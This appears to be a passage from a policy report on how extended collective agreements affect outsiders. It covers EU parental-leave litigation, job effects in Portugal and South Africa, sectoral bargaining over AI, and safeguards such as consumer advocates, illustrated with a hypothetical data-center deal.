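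UEAPME, an association of small and medium-sized firms, had not taken part in the negotiations. It claimed to represent more than 9 million businesses with over 30 million employees, according to European Voice (1998). The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had consulted UEAPME about its plans but left the choice of negotiators to the organizations. UEAPME argued that UNICE did not adequately represent small firms, and asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the directive or exempt small firms from it, according to Eurofound's *ECJ rejects UEAPME's case against the parental leave Directive* (1998).

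The court dismissed the case in June 1998 but set a test for later agreements. Thompsons' *EU social dialogue*, an analysis by a trade union law firm, explains the court's reasoning that an ordinary directive has democratic legitimacy because the elected European Parliament takes part in making it. Parliament had not taken part in this one, so the principle of democracy required "that the participation of the people be otherwise assured", in this case through employers and unions. The Commission and the ministers therefore had to check that the signatories, taken together, were "sufficiently representative" in relation to the agreement's content.

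The court said that no organization has a general right to join the talks and that numbers alone don't settle who is representative. The important facts were that the signatories covered all kinds of firms and had a general mandate. The court also considered whether the agreement took account of small firms' interests, which it did to some extent by letting countries make special arrangements for them.

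An excluded organization can challenge the law only if the signatories are not representative enough without it. It therefore has to prove most of its case before a court will agree to hear it. That is a high barrier, but it keeps excluded associations from routinely delaying a law that benefits millions of parents.

UEAPME did better outside court, where it and UNICE later agreed to work together more closely, as Eurofound's *European employers' organisations forge closer links within social dialogue* describes. A 2010 directive replaced the parental leave rules, and a note to the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/34/EC* (1996) lists UEAPME among the organizations that concluded the agreement behind the new directive. UNICE, by then renamed BusinessEurope, had good reason to include UEAPME, since an agreement without the small firms might have faced another lawsuit.

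The court's theory of democracy is harder to accept. The court treated employers and unions as a substitute for the people, which is plausible for parental leave because most of the adults affected are employers or employees. An agreement on AI in hospitals or schools would also affect patients and pupils, and adding more employers' associations would not represent them. The test is not in EU legislation, and the Commission introduced the idea in a 1993 policy paper, according to *Representativeness of European Sectoral Social Partner Organisations*.

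Officials can also refuse to extend an agreement. Groups representing national governments as employers and groups representing their employees agreed on common rules for informing and consulting civil servants, and jointly asked the Commission to propose them as law. It declined, and a federation of public service unions sued. In *EPSU v Commission* (2019), the General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, held that the Commission had discretion to refuse. This discretion may protect outsiders better than the right to sue does, but only when the Commission takes their interests into account.

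### What extension did to jobs in Portugal and South Africa

Critics of extension say that large firms use it to raise the costs of small ones. Portugal was an unusually good place to test this claim. Until 2011 its government extended almost every industry agreement, even though only about 11% of workers belonged to a union and 25% of firms to an employers' association. A new government took office on 21 June 2011, during a financial crisis, and immediately stopped extending agreements.

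In *No Extension without Representation*, Hijzen and Martins (2020) used the delay in processing extension requests, typically about six months, to compare employment in industries whose agreements were and were not extended. They studied 31 agreements. Most of those signed before March 2011 had been extended by June, while those signed from March onward stalled. Nobody negotiating in March could have known this would happen, because even the election was unexpected. The two groups should therefore have been similar except that the government extended only the first.

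Extending the agreements reduced employment growth by about 5 to 10 percentage points over a year, so an industry whose employment would otherwise have stayed level would have lost 5% to 10% of its jobs. In one of the main comparisons, the reduction was about twice as large at firms outside the employers' associations as at member firms. In another, member firms gained jobs while non-member firms lost them.

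Hijzen and Martins did not find significantly less harm where the association represented more of the industry. But few associations had members that together employed more than half of the industry's workers, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of majority representation. Hijzen and Martins also suggest that market leaders may dominate the talks, leaving small members with little influence.

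Back pay caused some of the harm. Portuguese extensions applied from the date of the original agreement, so employers outside the agreement owed several months of raises at once. If an agreement raised pay by €25 a month and the extension came six months later, a firm with 20 workers owed €3,000. Hijzen and Martins estimated that the effect would have been considerably smaller without the delay, and in one version of their estimate it disappeared.

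These results need some caution because they rest on only 31 agreements. The industries with extended agreements also had smaller firms and exported less, which Hijzen and Martins had to adjust for. The recession probably made the losses worse. Martins also helped design and run the policy as a junior minister from 2011 to 2013, which gave him a stake in the answer. On the other hand, the study left out new firms, so it could not count jobs at businesses that never opened because of the higher wages.

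South Africa extends agreements through bargaining councils, in which employers' organizations and unions negotiate for an industry, often in only part of the country. Centralized bargaining governs the contracts of about 30% of the country's workers, according to Bassier (2021). *High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms* (Magruder 2012) compared places on either side of the boundaries where an agreement stops applying. The agreements reduced employment in an industry by 8% to 13%, and small firms lost the most jobs. Firms moving to the uncovered side did not explain the difference.

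The losses in both countries fell mainly on the firms least likely to have negotiated. But Hijzen and Martins cite Dutch research that found little effect on employment, and a comparison of countries in which wider coverage had no systematic link with unemployment. They suggest that strict Dutch tests of representativeness may explain the Dutch result. The Portuguese and South African studies are stronger evidence about cause, because they compare similar industries or neighboring places. But they cover two poorly designed or unusually strict systems during hard times, so they don't show that every extension destroys jobs.

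### Higher pay for those who keep their jobs

Extension is meant to raise standards for unorganized workers, and there is evidence that it does. Hayter and Visser (2021), in *Making collective bargaining more inclusive*, used data from 80 countries and concluded that it can protect vulnerable workers. Hijzen and Martins found that the Portuguese job losses probably came from higher wages for the lowest paid, so those who kept their jobs earned more. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reported in 2018 that countries with coordinated bargaining had higher employment and less wage inequality than those where each firm bargained alone. That is a correlation, and these countries differ in many other ways, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that wide agreements always reduce employment.

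Some benefits may reach people not covered by any agreement. Bassier (2022), in *Collective bargaining and spillovers in local labor markets*, studied South African firms that are outside the agreements but compete for the same workers. His model predicts that these firms raise pay when a nearby agreement raises it, because otherwise their staff would leave.

Suppose 1,000 workers earn €1,000 a month, and an extension raises their pay by 6% but eliminates 50 jobs. The 950 who remain gain €57,000 a month in total, and the 50 lose €50,000. Total pay rises, and a union that represented all 1,000 might accept the deal if it could compensate the 50. But the agreement doesn't provide for compensation, and the 50 probably worked at small firms that weren't represented in the negotiations.

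### People without a seat

The central insider-outsider criticism is that unions speak for people who have jobs, and employers' associations for firms that already exist. Two theoretical papers cited by Hijzen and Martins explain why both might welcome an extension. Large, productive firms benefit when less productive competitors have to pay more, and an association can use extension to keep new firms out. Hayter and Visser report that when Australia introduced compulsory wage arbitration in 1904, employers who paid fair wages got tariffs against cheap producers. Consumers paid for that bargain, as did foreign workers who could no longer sell to Australians.

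The unemployed have the most to lose. An article for the Helen Suzman Foundation, a South African think tank, argues that fast-rising minimum wages outside the cities helped drive many clothing factories out of business, though Chinese competition also did much damage. Well-paid, skilled workers kept their jobs in more mechanized factories. The article calls this tragic for millions of unskilled people whose only hope was more jobs that needed their labor.

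Defenders of extension reply that workers at small firms have no voice without it either. A translator at an agency with 10 employees probably has no union, so her employer sets her terms. Extension gives her minimum terms that she could not have won herself. Hayter and Visser add that the government has a duty to prevent extension from being misused at the expense of consumers, new firms or people looking for work. Ministers can refuse requests, and in some countries they can exempt particular firms. They can do this well only if they hear from the people affected, who are harder to organize than a small group of firms.

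Some bodies have therefore added seats for other groups. In 1996 Ireland brought voluntary groups, including a national organization of the unemployed, into the talks on its national agreement. They had a say on social policy, but unions and employers still negotiated pay separately. In 2003 several groups refused to endorse a new agreement and lost their places, so groups with a seat were under pressure to consent, as Schmitter's definition would suggest.

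South Africa's national economic council includes community organizations alongside government, business and labor, but the bargaining councils that set wages for clothing workers consist of employers' organizations and unions. An unemployed seamstress may therefore be represented in discussions of national economic policy but not when a bargaining council sets the wage that affects her chance of a job.

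California went further with its Fast Food Council, which a 2023 law created to set standards for large restaurant chains. The chains, franchise owners, employees and workers' advocates each have two votes. The council's chair, a member of the public with no ties to either side, has the ninth. The chair decides the outcome if business and labor split four to four, but if they agree on a deal that raises prices for customers, they can outvote the chair eight to one.

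### Bargaining over AI for a whole industry

The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026) argues that high union membership has not always been enough to protect workers when technology changed, and that bargaining for a whole sector could help. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups, says unions have won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. It supports the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form a union and win a first contract. The Roosevelt Institute's *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026) calls for labor reforms to counterbalance the AI industry.

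All three aim to give workers more power, which is different from representing everyone an agreement affects. The PRO Act would mostly help workers organize one employer at a time. A standards board like California's could cover nonunion firms immediately, because it sets minimum terms by law and doesn't need a union in each workplace.

Sector-wide rules would solve a problem that separate contracts can't. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes competing firms that automate more than is good for them as a group, and no pact between them lasts. If five of seven such firms and their unions signed an agreement and the government extended it, the other two would have to comply, and labor inspectors could check that they did. The firms would also have less to fear from antitrust law if a public authority made the decision. Customers might still pay higher prices, and a foreign competitor could ignore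 the agreement.

The harm to small firms would depend on how the rules were designed. Suppose a board for call centers requires each company to employ an AI compliance officer at $120,000 a year. That would cost a company with 5,000 agents $24 per agent, and one with 20 agents $6,000 per agent. Large call centers might propose such a rule themselves. A duty to pay severance of 20% of the annual wage to anyone replaced by AI would cost both companies the same for each displaced agent, so it would be much less useful for driving out small competitors.

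The Portuguese experience suggests that a board should avoid back pay and, more generally, give small firms time to prepare. It is weaker evidence of how many jobs an AI rule would eliminate, since the Portuguese agreements mainly raised wages. A month's notice before a company introduces AI should cost much less than a raise. The effect of severance pay is less certain, because it makes replacing a worker more expensive but could also make a company hesitate to hire one.

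A board for call centers would still leave out some people. Callers disagree about automation, since some prefer a quick answer from a machine and others want to speak to a person. Workers in the Philippines who handle American calls could lose work if the rules favored agents in the United States, or gain it if the rules made American agents more expensive. A public member might speak for callers, but nobody on the board would have a mandate to represent the Philippine workers.

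### Singapore's jobs council

Singapore chose a milder form of tripartism. On 29 April 2026 the manpower minister and the heads of the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC) and the employers' federation announced plans for a Tripartite Jobs Council, according to NTUC (2026). The Ministry of Manpower promised "concrete actions" to help workers and businesses with AI in *MOM, NTUC, SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council To Address AI's Impact*. The idea came from the unions, according to a summary by the law firm WongPartnership, *Tripartite Jobs Council to address AI's impact on workers, jobs and businesses* (2026). In June the ministry described the council to the ILO's annual conference.

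The council appears to rely on money and persuasion. It builds on existing programs, including a S$400 million package that pays up to S$150,000 toward a company's plans to redesign jobs, as Singapore Law Watch's *Parliament supports motion on no jobless growth amid AI disruption* (2026) reports. A company that wants to replace its bookkeepers with software could use such a grant to retrain them for other work, but the grants don't stop it from dismissing them instead.

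An arrangement like this can't do much harm to firms outside the employers' federation, since it doesn't impose wages or severance on them. The cost falls on taxpayers, whom the government represents. But unlike an extended agreement, it gives the bookkeepers nothing they could enforce. They depend on NTUC to press for more. NTUC has worked closely with the governing party for decades, and its leaders have often been cabinet ministers. In Schmitter's terms, this system is closer to state control than Sweden's is. These ties probably helped the three partners act quickly, but they may make the unions less willing to oppose a government that wants companies to adopt AI.

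Foreign workers are in an even weaker position. Singapore has more than a million of them, and they can't vote there. The government's offer of six months of free access to premium AI tools is for Singaporeans who take selected courses, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *114th International Labour Conference* statement.

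## Safeguards for absent parties, compared on one example

Singapore's foreign workers are among many outsiders who have a stake in an AI deal but no say in it. A government that wants to help such people has to decide which of them deserve protection.

Philosophers of democracy have proposed the all-affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren notes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017) that the principle appeals to people's basic wish for some control over decisions that significantly affect their lives.

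### Nearly everyone, or only some

The principle is much broader than it sounds. Suppose a city lets people vote on a data center only if the result will affect them. Electricity customers across the region may pay more if the project goes ahead but lose nothing if voters reject it, so they should have a vote only if it is approved. The city therefore can't decide who may vote until it knows the result, which depends on who votes.

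The political philosopher Robert Goodin dealt with this problem in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) by including everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. He accepts in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that, ideally, everyone in the world would then vote on everything. He isn't worried about including too many people, because he assumes that people vote purely on their interests, so those with no stake would vote at random and not affect the outcome. But a man in Oregon who dislikes data centers would vote against one in Michigan every time, although it wouldn't affect him.

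*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it leaves the principle unable to settle who belongs to the group that decides, which was its original purpose. That reading also doesn't help an official who has one afternoon for a hearing.

A government could use one of three narrower tests:

- It could protect people who would suffer serious harm. This leaves out people who each lose a little, even if they lose a fortune between them.
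- It could protect people who would lose a legal right. This leaves out a household that keeps all its rights and pays a higher bill.
- It could protect people who have no power to leave. This leaves out a family that could escape the noise of a building site only by selling its house.

### An agreement to build a data center

Suppose a developer, a council of building-trades unions and a city agree on a data center. The developer gets its permit, the unions get 3,000 construction jobs for three years, and the city gets money for its schools. The local utility has to build new power lines, which cost $100 million a year for 15 years. The developer pays $40 million a year of that. The utility's 1.5 million other customers pay the remaining $60 million, or $40 each per year, which adds up to $600 each over the 15 years.

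The agreement affects outsiders in all four ways a deal can. An electrician who works for a union contractor but never joined the union is legally bound by the union's wage terms. A farmer loses the field she rents because her landlord sells it to the developer. A nonunion contractor can't bid for the work. Electricity customers have to pay for power lines they didn't need.

Losing the field may be a serious harm, and the electrician has lost the right to bargain for herself. The customers meet neither of those tests, but they can't leave, because the utility has a monopoly. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Pennsylvania must act now to protect customers from data center energy costs* (2025) says they cannot "opt out of paying for utility investments". Whether people can leave seems the right test for the customers, since $60 million a year is a large loss even though each customer's share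 is small.

The $60 million is an assumption. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centers modestly lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, perhaps because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. For the average household, data center growth in its state from 2019 to 2024 reduced rates by 6%. Future supply shortages could reverse this effect, according to the study. A real agreement might therefore save other customers money, so someone has to check its effect on their bills.

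Even if the customers deserve a say, it is unclear how much influence they should have. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, some philosophers would give everyone affected an equal chance to take part, while others would give people influence in proportion to their stakes. With equal votes, the 1.5 million customers could outvote the 3,000 workers no matter how much the jobs were worth. With proportional votes, a worker who gained $60,000 would have 100 times the influence of a customer who lost $600. But a developer that expected to gain $1 billion would have more influence than all the customers combined, who would lose $900 million in total.

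*Defining the demos* suggests avoiding this difficulty by limiting what a group may do to other people instead of widening the group. A legislature could let the developer, the unions and the city decide whatever they like, provided they don't leave the cost to anyone else. Minnesota has a law that is supposed to protect other customers from all of the electricity costs of data centers. Someone still has to enforce such a law. The state's attorney general warned that Google's planned data center in Pine Island could cost customers of the utility Xcel billions (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison’s office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency*). Florida also has a new law to protect customers, and by August 2026 a large energy company was already probing how strictly the state would apply it (Payne, 2026, *New state law to protect consumers from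 data center costs*).

### Publishing the terms and asking for comments

Publication is the cheapest safeguard, since its main cost would be the signatories' lawyers' time. They would post the whole agreement, with the utility's estimate of who pays for the lines, perhaps 60 days before they sign. The developer has a fair reason to hide a few details from its rivals, such as the design of its computing equipment, but not the $60 million.

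Few customers would read the agreement. It would cost a customer $40 this year, and two hours spent reading a long contract are worth as much to someone who values her time at $20 an hour. Publication mainly helps people who read such documents for their jobs, including reporters and lawyers in an attorney general's office.

The city or the state's utility commission could also use notice and comment, which takes longer. Pennsylvania's commission held a hearing on very large electricity users in April 2025. It adopted a draft set of terms in November and took comments until 22 December (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, *PUC Announces Publication of Tentative Order on Model Tariff*, 2025). On 30 April 2026 the commissioners voted 5–0 to advance a model for utilities to follow (Aton, *Pennsylvania moves to shift grid costs to data centers*, 2026).

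The process took a year and produced guidance. In November 2026 the state's consumer advocate, who represents utility customers, filed a complaint seeking binding rules that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades, according to Keith's *Pa. Consumer Advocate Files Complaint Aimed at Forcing Data Centers to Pay* (2026).

Comments also come mostly from people who are already organized. In Ontario, large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation before the energy regulator, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016). If the unions persuaded a tenth of the 3,000 workers to write to the city in favor of the data center, and one electricity customer in 10,000 wrote to oppose it, the city would get 300 letters in favor and 150 against. Officials could ignore all the letters, just as a labor minister can ignore comments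 before extending a wage agreement.

### Opting out, or trusting a reviewer

An opt-out can protect an author who hears of a licence in time, but it can't work for the cost of shared power lines. If 500,000 of 1.5 million customers opted out, the rest would owe $60 each instead of $40. More of them would then leave, raising the charge again. Exclusive representation also prevents the electrician from opting out.

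The utility commission could review the electricity contract before it takes effect and refuse to let the utility charge other customers for the lines. The review would take some months of state staff time, and the utility would bring lawyers and experts whose fees it can often recover from customers. The commission couldn't help the farmer or the nonunion contractor, because its job is to regulate utilities.

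Review by a commission does not guarantee a good result. Commissions also set the return on equity, the profit a utility's shareholders may earn on the money they have invested. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) compared four decades of these decisions with estimates of the returns investors would have required. It found that excess returns cost American consumers about $7 billion a year, with estimates ranging from $3 billion to $11 billion.

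Utilities decide when to ask for a review, which may explain part of the excess. Allowed returns rise fairly quickly when borrowing becomes more expensive but fall slowly when it becomes cheaper. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that commissions tended to approve lower returns in fully litigated cases. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that commissions do better when somebody argues with the utility.

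### Paying someone to object

A state could hire a lawyer and an economist to do that arguing. Most American states have a consumer advocate's office, paid for from the state budget or by a fee on utilities. Legislators created these offices because utility decisions greatly affect customers who could not realistically take part in the complex proceedings, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*. Most have a legal right to take part in every case before the commission, according to RMI's *Public Advocate* (2025).

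*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) compares 1,349 major rate reviews of 186 electric utilities from 1980 to 2007 in states with and without a consumer advocate. The comparison adjusts for fuel costs, interest rates, party control and lasting differences between states, and allows for the possibility that utilities delay a review when they expect opposition.

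Commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns on equity 0.45 percentage points lower, when the average was 13.5%. For the average utility, which had $1.75 billion of equity in 2007, the difference came to $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of operating income. It would save a household $6.12 a year.

The second effect was larger. Households normally pay more per unit of electricity than factories and offices, and the gap was narrower in states with an advocate. That saved the average household $42 a year, or 3.6% of its bill, and the other customers paid for this saving. The estimate depends on only three states that created an advocate between 1990 and 2007, and Fremeth and colleagues advise caution about it.

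Fremeth and colleagues describe a 2006 case that shows how an advocate can change a decision. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, asked the Illinois commission for a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, hired an expert who calculated that the return should be much lower. The commission allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended. Commissioners have to justify their decisions with the evidence before them, so an advocate who adds evidence gives them grounds to refuse a request.

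The study records whether a state had an advocate, not whether the advocate took part in a particular case. States that create an advocate may have become tougher on utilities for other reasons. To check this, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states had an advocate, and found an even larger effect, 0.83 points. The check isn't fully convincing, because a state that has an ombudsman may also appoint tougher utility commissioners.

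The study also found that a utility was 14 percentage points less likely to go through a rate review in a state with an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues think utilities control their costs better when they expect a challenge, which would be good for customers. But Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities wait longer between cases when their existing return is generous, so fewer reviews could also mean that customers keep paying an outdated price.

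An advocate looks like a good investment for the customers in the invented data center example. The average office cost $1 million to $2 million in 2009. At $2 million, an office would cost each of the 1.5 million customers about $1.33, and it would pay for itself if it persuaded the commission to charge the developer one-thirtieth of the $60 million.

However, the household discount could come at other customers' expense. If 1.3 million of the customers are households and 200,000 are businesses, an advocate who cut each household's share from $40 to $30 without charging the developer more would raise each business's share from $40 to $105. Pennsylvania has a separate advocate for small businesses, who filed *Comments of the Office of Small Business Advocate* when the commission was considering terms for data centers.

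States can also pay private groups to take part in cases. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Michigan gave $2.1 million to five organizations, which participated in 15 cases. In one, DTE asked to raise household electricity rates by 13.9% and got 6.38%, a reduction the paper credits to two of the groups. But Michigan's attorney general also receives money to argue for customers, and the board that awards the grants listed the same $124 million of savings beside two different groups. The savings are probably real, but it is hard to tell who was responsible for them.

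The timing of payments affects who can take part. Michigan pays groups as they spend the money. California pays after a case ends, and between 2008 and 2012 its commission decided only 6% of claims within the 75-day legal deadline. One organization told Westbrook and colleagues that it gets paid, on average, about 30 months after a case opens. As a result, the same few experienced groups tend to appear repeatedly, and customers too poor to pay their bills often have nobody to speak for them.

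### Whether the advocate stays loyal

An advocate is a kind of guardian. Goodin says that a guardian for people who can't vote, such as children and future generations, needs to know what those people want and care enough to act on it. Parents usually meet both conditions, but a state official who represents 1.5 million strangers might meet neither.

Politicians appoint the advocate, so they can choose someone who won't cause trouble. Governors choose the advocate in 15 of the 33 states that Fremeth and colleagues studied, and attorneys general do in seven. A governor who has just announced 3,000 jobs may not want an advocate who delays them. The National Council on Electricity Policy (2022) counted five states with no consumer advocate.

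Politicians can also create an advocate to protect their supporters. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) examines why 31 states set up these offices. It finds that Democratic state governments were more likely to do so when they were less sure of winning the next election. An advocate's office lets a government keep helping the customers who support it after it loses power. The motive may be selfish, but it gives the office some protection from a later governor who dislikes it. In 2013, Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its office.

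The utility can also try to influence the commission. A federal law of 1935 barred many electric utilities from giving company money to state politicians. Congress repealed it in 2005, which made such gifts legal in 30 states, while 20 states kept their own bans. Van Orden's *Power Play* compares the two groups. In the 30 states, utilities increased their political contributions by about $46,000 a year, and commissions allowed them returns on equity 0.4 percentage points higher, worth about $4 million a year to each utility. That increase is almost as large as the reduction an advocate achieves, so a state that hires an advocate and legalizes the gifts might end up with about the same returns as before.

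Advocates are also getting busier. Katz and Schneider (2023) found that they now work through task forces, public meetings, legislative hearings and press conferences as well as rate cases. An office with a staff of 10 to 15 has to skip some cases, and Fremeth and colleagues expect it to concentrate on the largest utilities. A law could protect the office by giving its head a fixed term and barring the governor from cutting its budget. The law could also give the office the right to see the full text of every data center contract.

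### A seat with a vote, and the cost of a veto

The developer, the unions and the city could give the customers a fourth seat at the negotiating table. No organization represents all 1.5 million customers, some of whom are electricians who want the work, but the consumer advocate might be the best choice to fill the seat.

If three votes out of four are enough to approve the agreement, the other parties can ignore the customers. If all four must agree, the customers have a veto, and the other parties will have to offer them something in return for the $60 million a year. A veto is the strongest protection the customers could have, but it can stop good projects as well as bad ones.

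A person with a veto can demand far more than the harm she would suffer. If every month of delay costs the developer $20 million, a neighbor who expects $50,000 of harm from noise and dust could ask for $5 million to withdraw her objection. Each additional veto also makes a deal less likely. If ten groups each have a veto, and each is independently 90% likely to accept a reasonable deal, the chance that they all accept is about 35%.

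Delay also hurts people who have no veto. If the 3,000 workers would each earn $8,000 a month, every month of delay postpones $24 million in wages, although some would find other work. The customers' representative has little reason to hurry, since customers save $5 million each month the lines aren't built. One compromise would let the representative halt the project once, for 90 days, while the commission decides whether the objection has merit.

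Adding participants usually slows a process, even when none of them has a veto. One person told Westbrook and colleagues that they loved having outside groups in cases, but that "it does slow everything down" when the groups don't know the procedure.

### Payment, expiry, open terms and lawsuits

Compensation would address the customers' problem directly. The commission would order the developer to pay the missing $60 million a year when it approved the electricity contract. The signatories would then go ahead only if they gained more than that from the project. Collecting the money would cost little because the utility already bills everyone.

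The cost is hard to measure. The developer would hire an expert to say that its data center lowers everyone's rates, and the evidence from 2015 to 2024 would support that expert. The commission would need an advocate to respond to the expert. Compensation also suits the farmer, who could be paid for her moving costs and the value of a lost harvest. It doesn't suit the contractor, because paying every firm that loses a chance to bid would make almost any building project unaffordable.

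An expiry date would force the parties to renegotiate after, for example, five years. This would help the contractor, who could ask the city to open later work to nonunion firms. It could hurt the electricity customers, because the utility needs 15 years to pay for its lines. If the developer left after five, the other customers would have to pay the whole $100 million a year, or about $67 each. The developer's duty to pay for the lines should therefore continue after any expiry date.

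The city could also open the terms to later entrants. A nonunion contractor could bid if it paid the union wage and put the same amount into training apprentices. The unions would lose their exclusive claim to the jobs, and might then lose interest in supporting the project. Opening the developer's terms to other companies would be worse for the customers, because a second data center on the same terms would cost them another $60 million a year.

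With a right to sue, customers would need to bring a class action, since nobody will sue alone over $40, and they would have to show that the utility or the developer had broken a law. A statute like Minnesota's could provide that law and let the advocate sue too. Lawsuits are slow, and after three years in court the customers would have paid $180 million. If their lawyers took a quarter of the refund, the customers would lose $45 million of it. Opponents could also sue just to delay construction, so the statute might require them to sue within 60 days of publication.

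The table shows what each safeguard would do for the four outsiders to this agreement.

| Safeguard | Legally bound: nonmember electrician | Someone else holds the right: tenant farmer | Shut out: nonunion contractor | Left with costs: electricity customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of terms | Shows what governs her pay | Early warning to look for other land | Evidence for a possible antitrust claim | Useful to reporters and the advocate |
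| Notice and comment | Little, since the union sets her terms | Can ask the city for conditions on the permit | Can ask the city for open bidding | Weak, because few will write |
| Opt-out | Possible in theory, but US law forbids it | None, because the landlord owns the field | Useless, since he wants to get in | Impossible with shared lines |
| Review by a court or agency | Court can enforce fair representation | Only for a breach of her lease | Antitrust court, subject to the labor exemptions | Good if the commission has the figures |
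| Publicly funded advocate | None | None | None | Good, with evidence of lower bills |
| Seat with a vote | Could vote on the union's terms | Weak without a veto | Weak without a veto | Weak without a veto, slow with one |
| Compensation | Seldom relevant | Good for moving costs and lost crops | Hard to justify | Best fit, if someone can measure the cost |
| Expiry date | New terms at each renewal | Too late to save the field | Chance to bid for later work | Risky unless the developer still pays for the lines |
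| Terms open to later entrants | None | None | Best fit | Could double the cost |
| Right to sue | Against the union, for bad faith | Only under her lease | Only if the restriction breaks antitrust law | Needs a statute and someone to sue for them |
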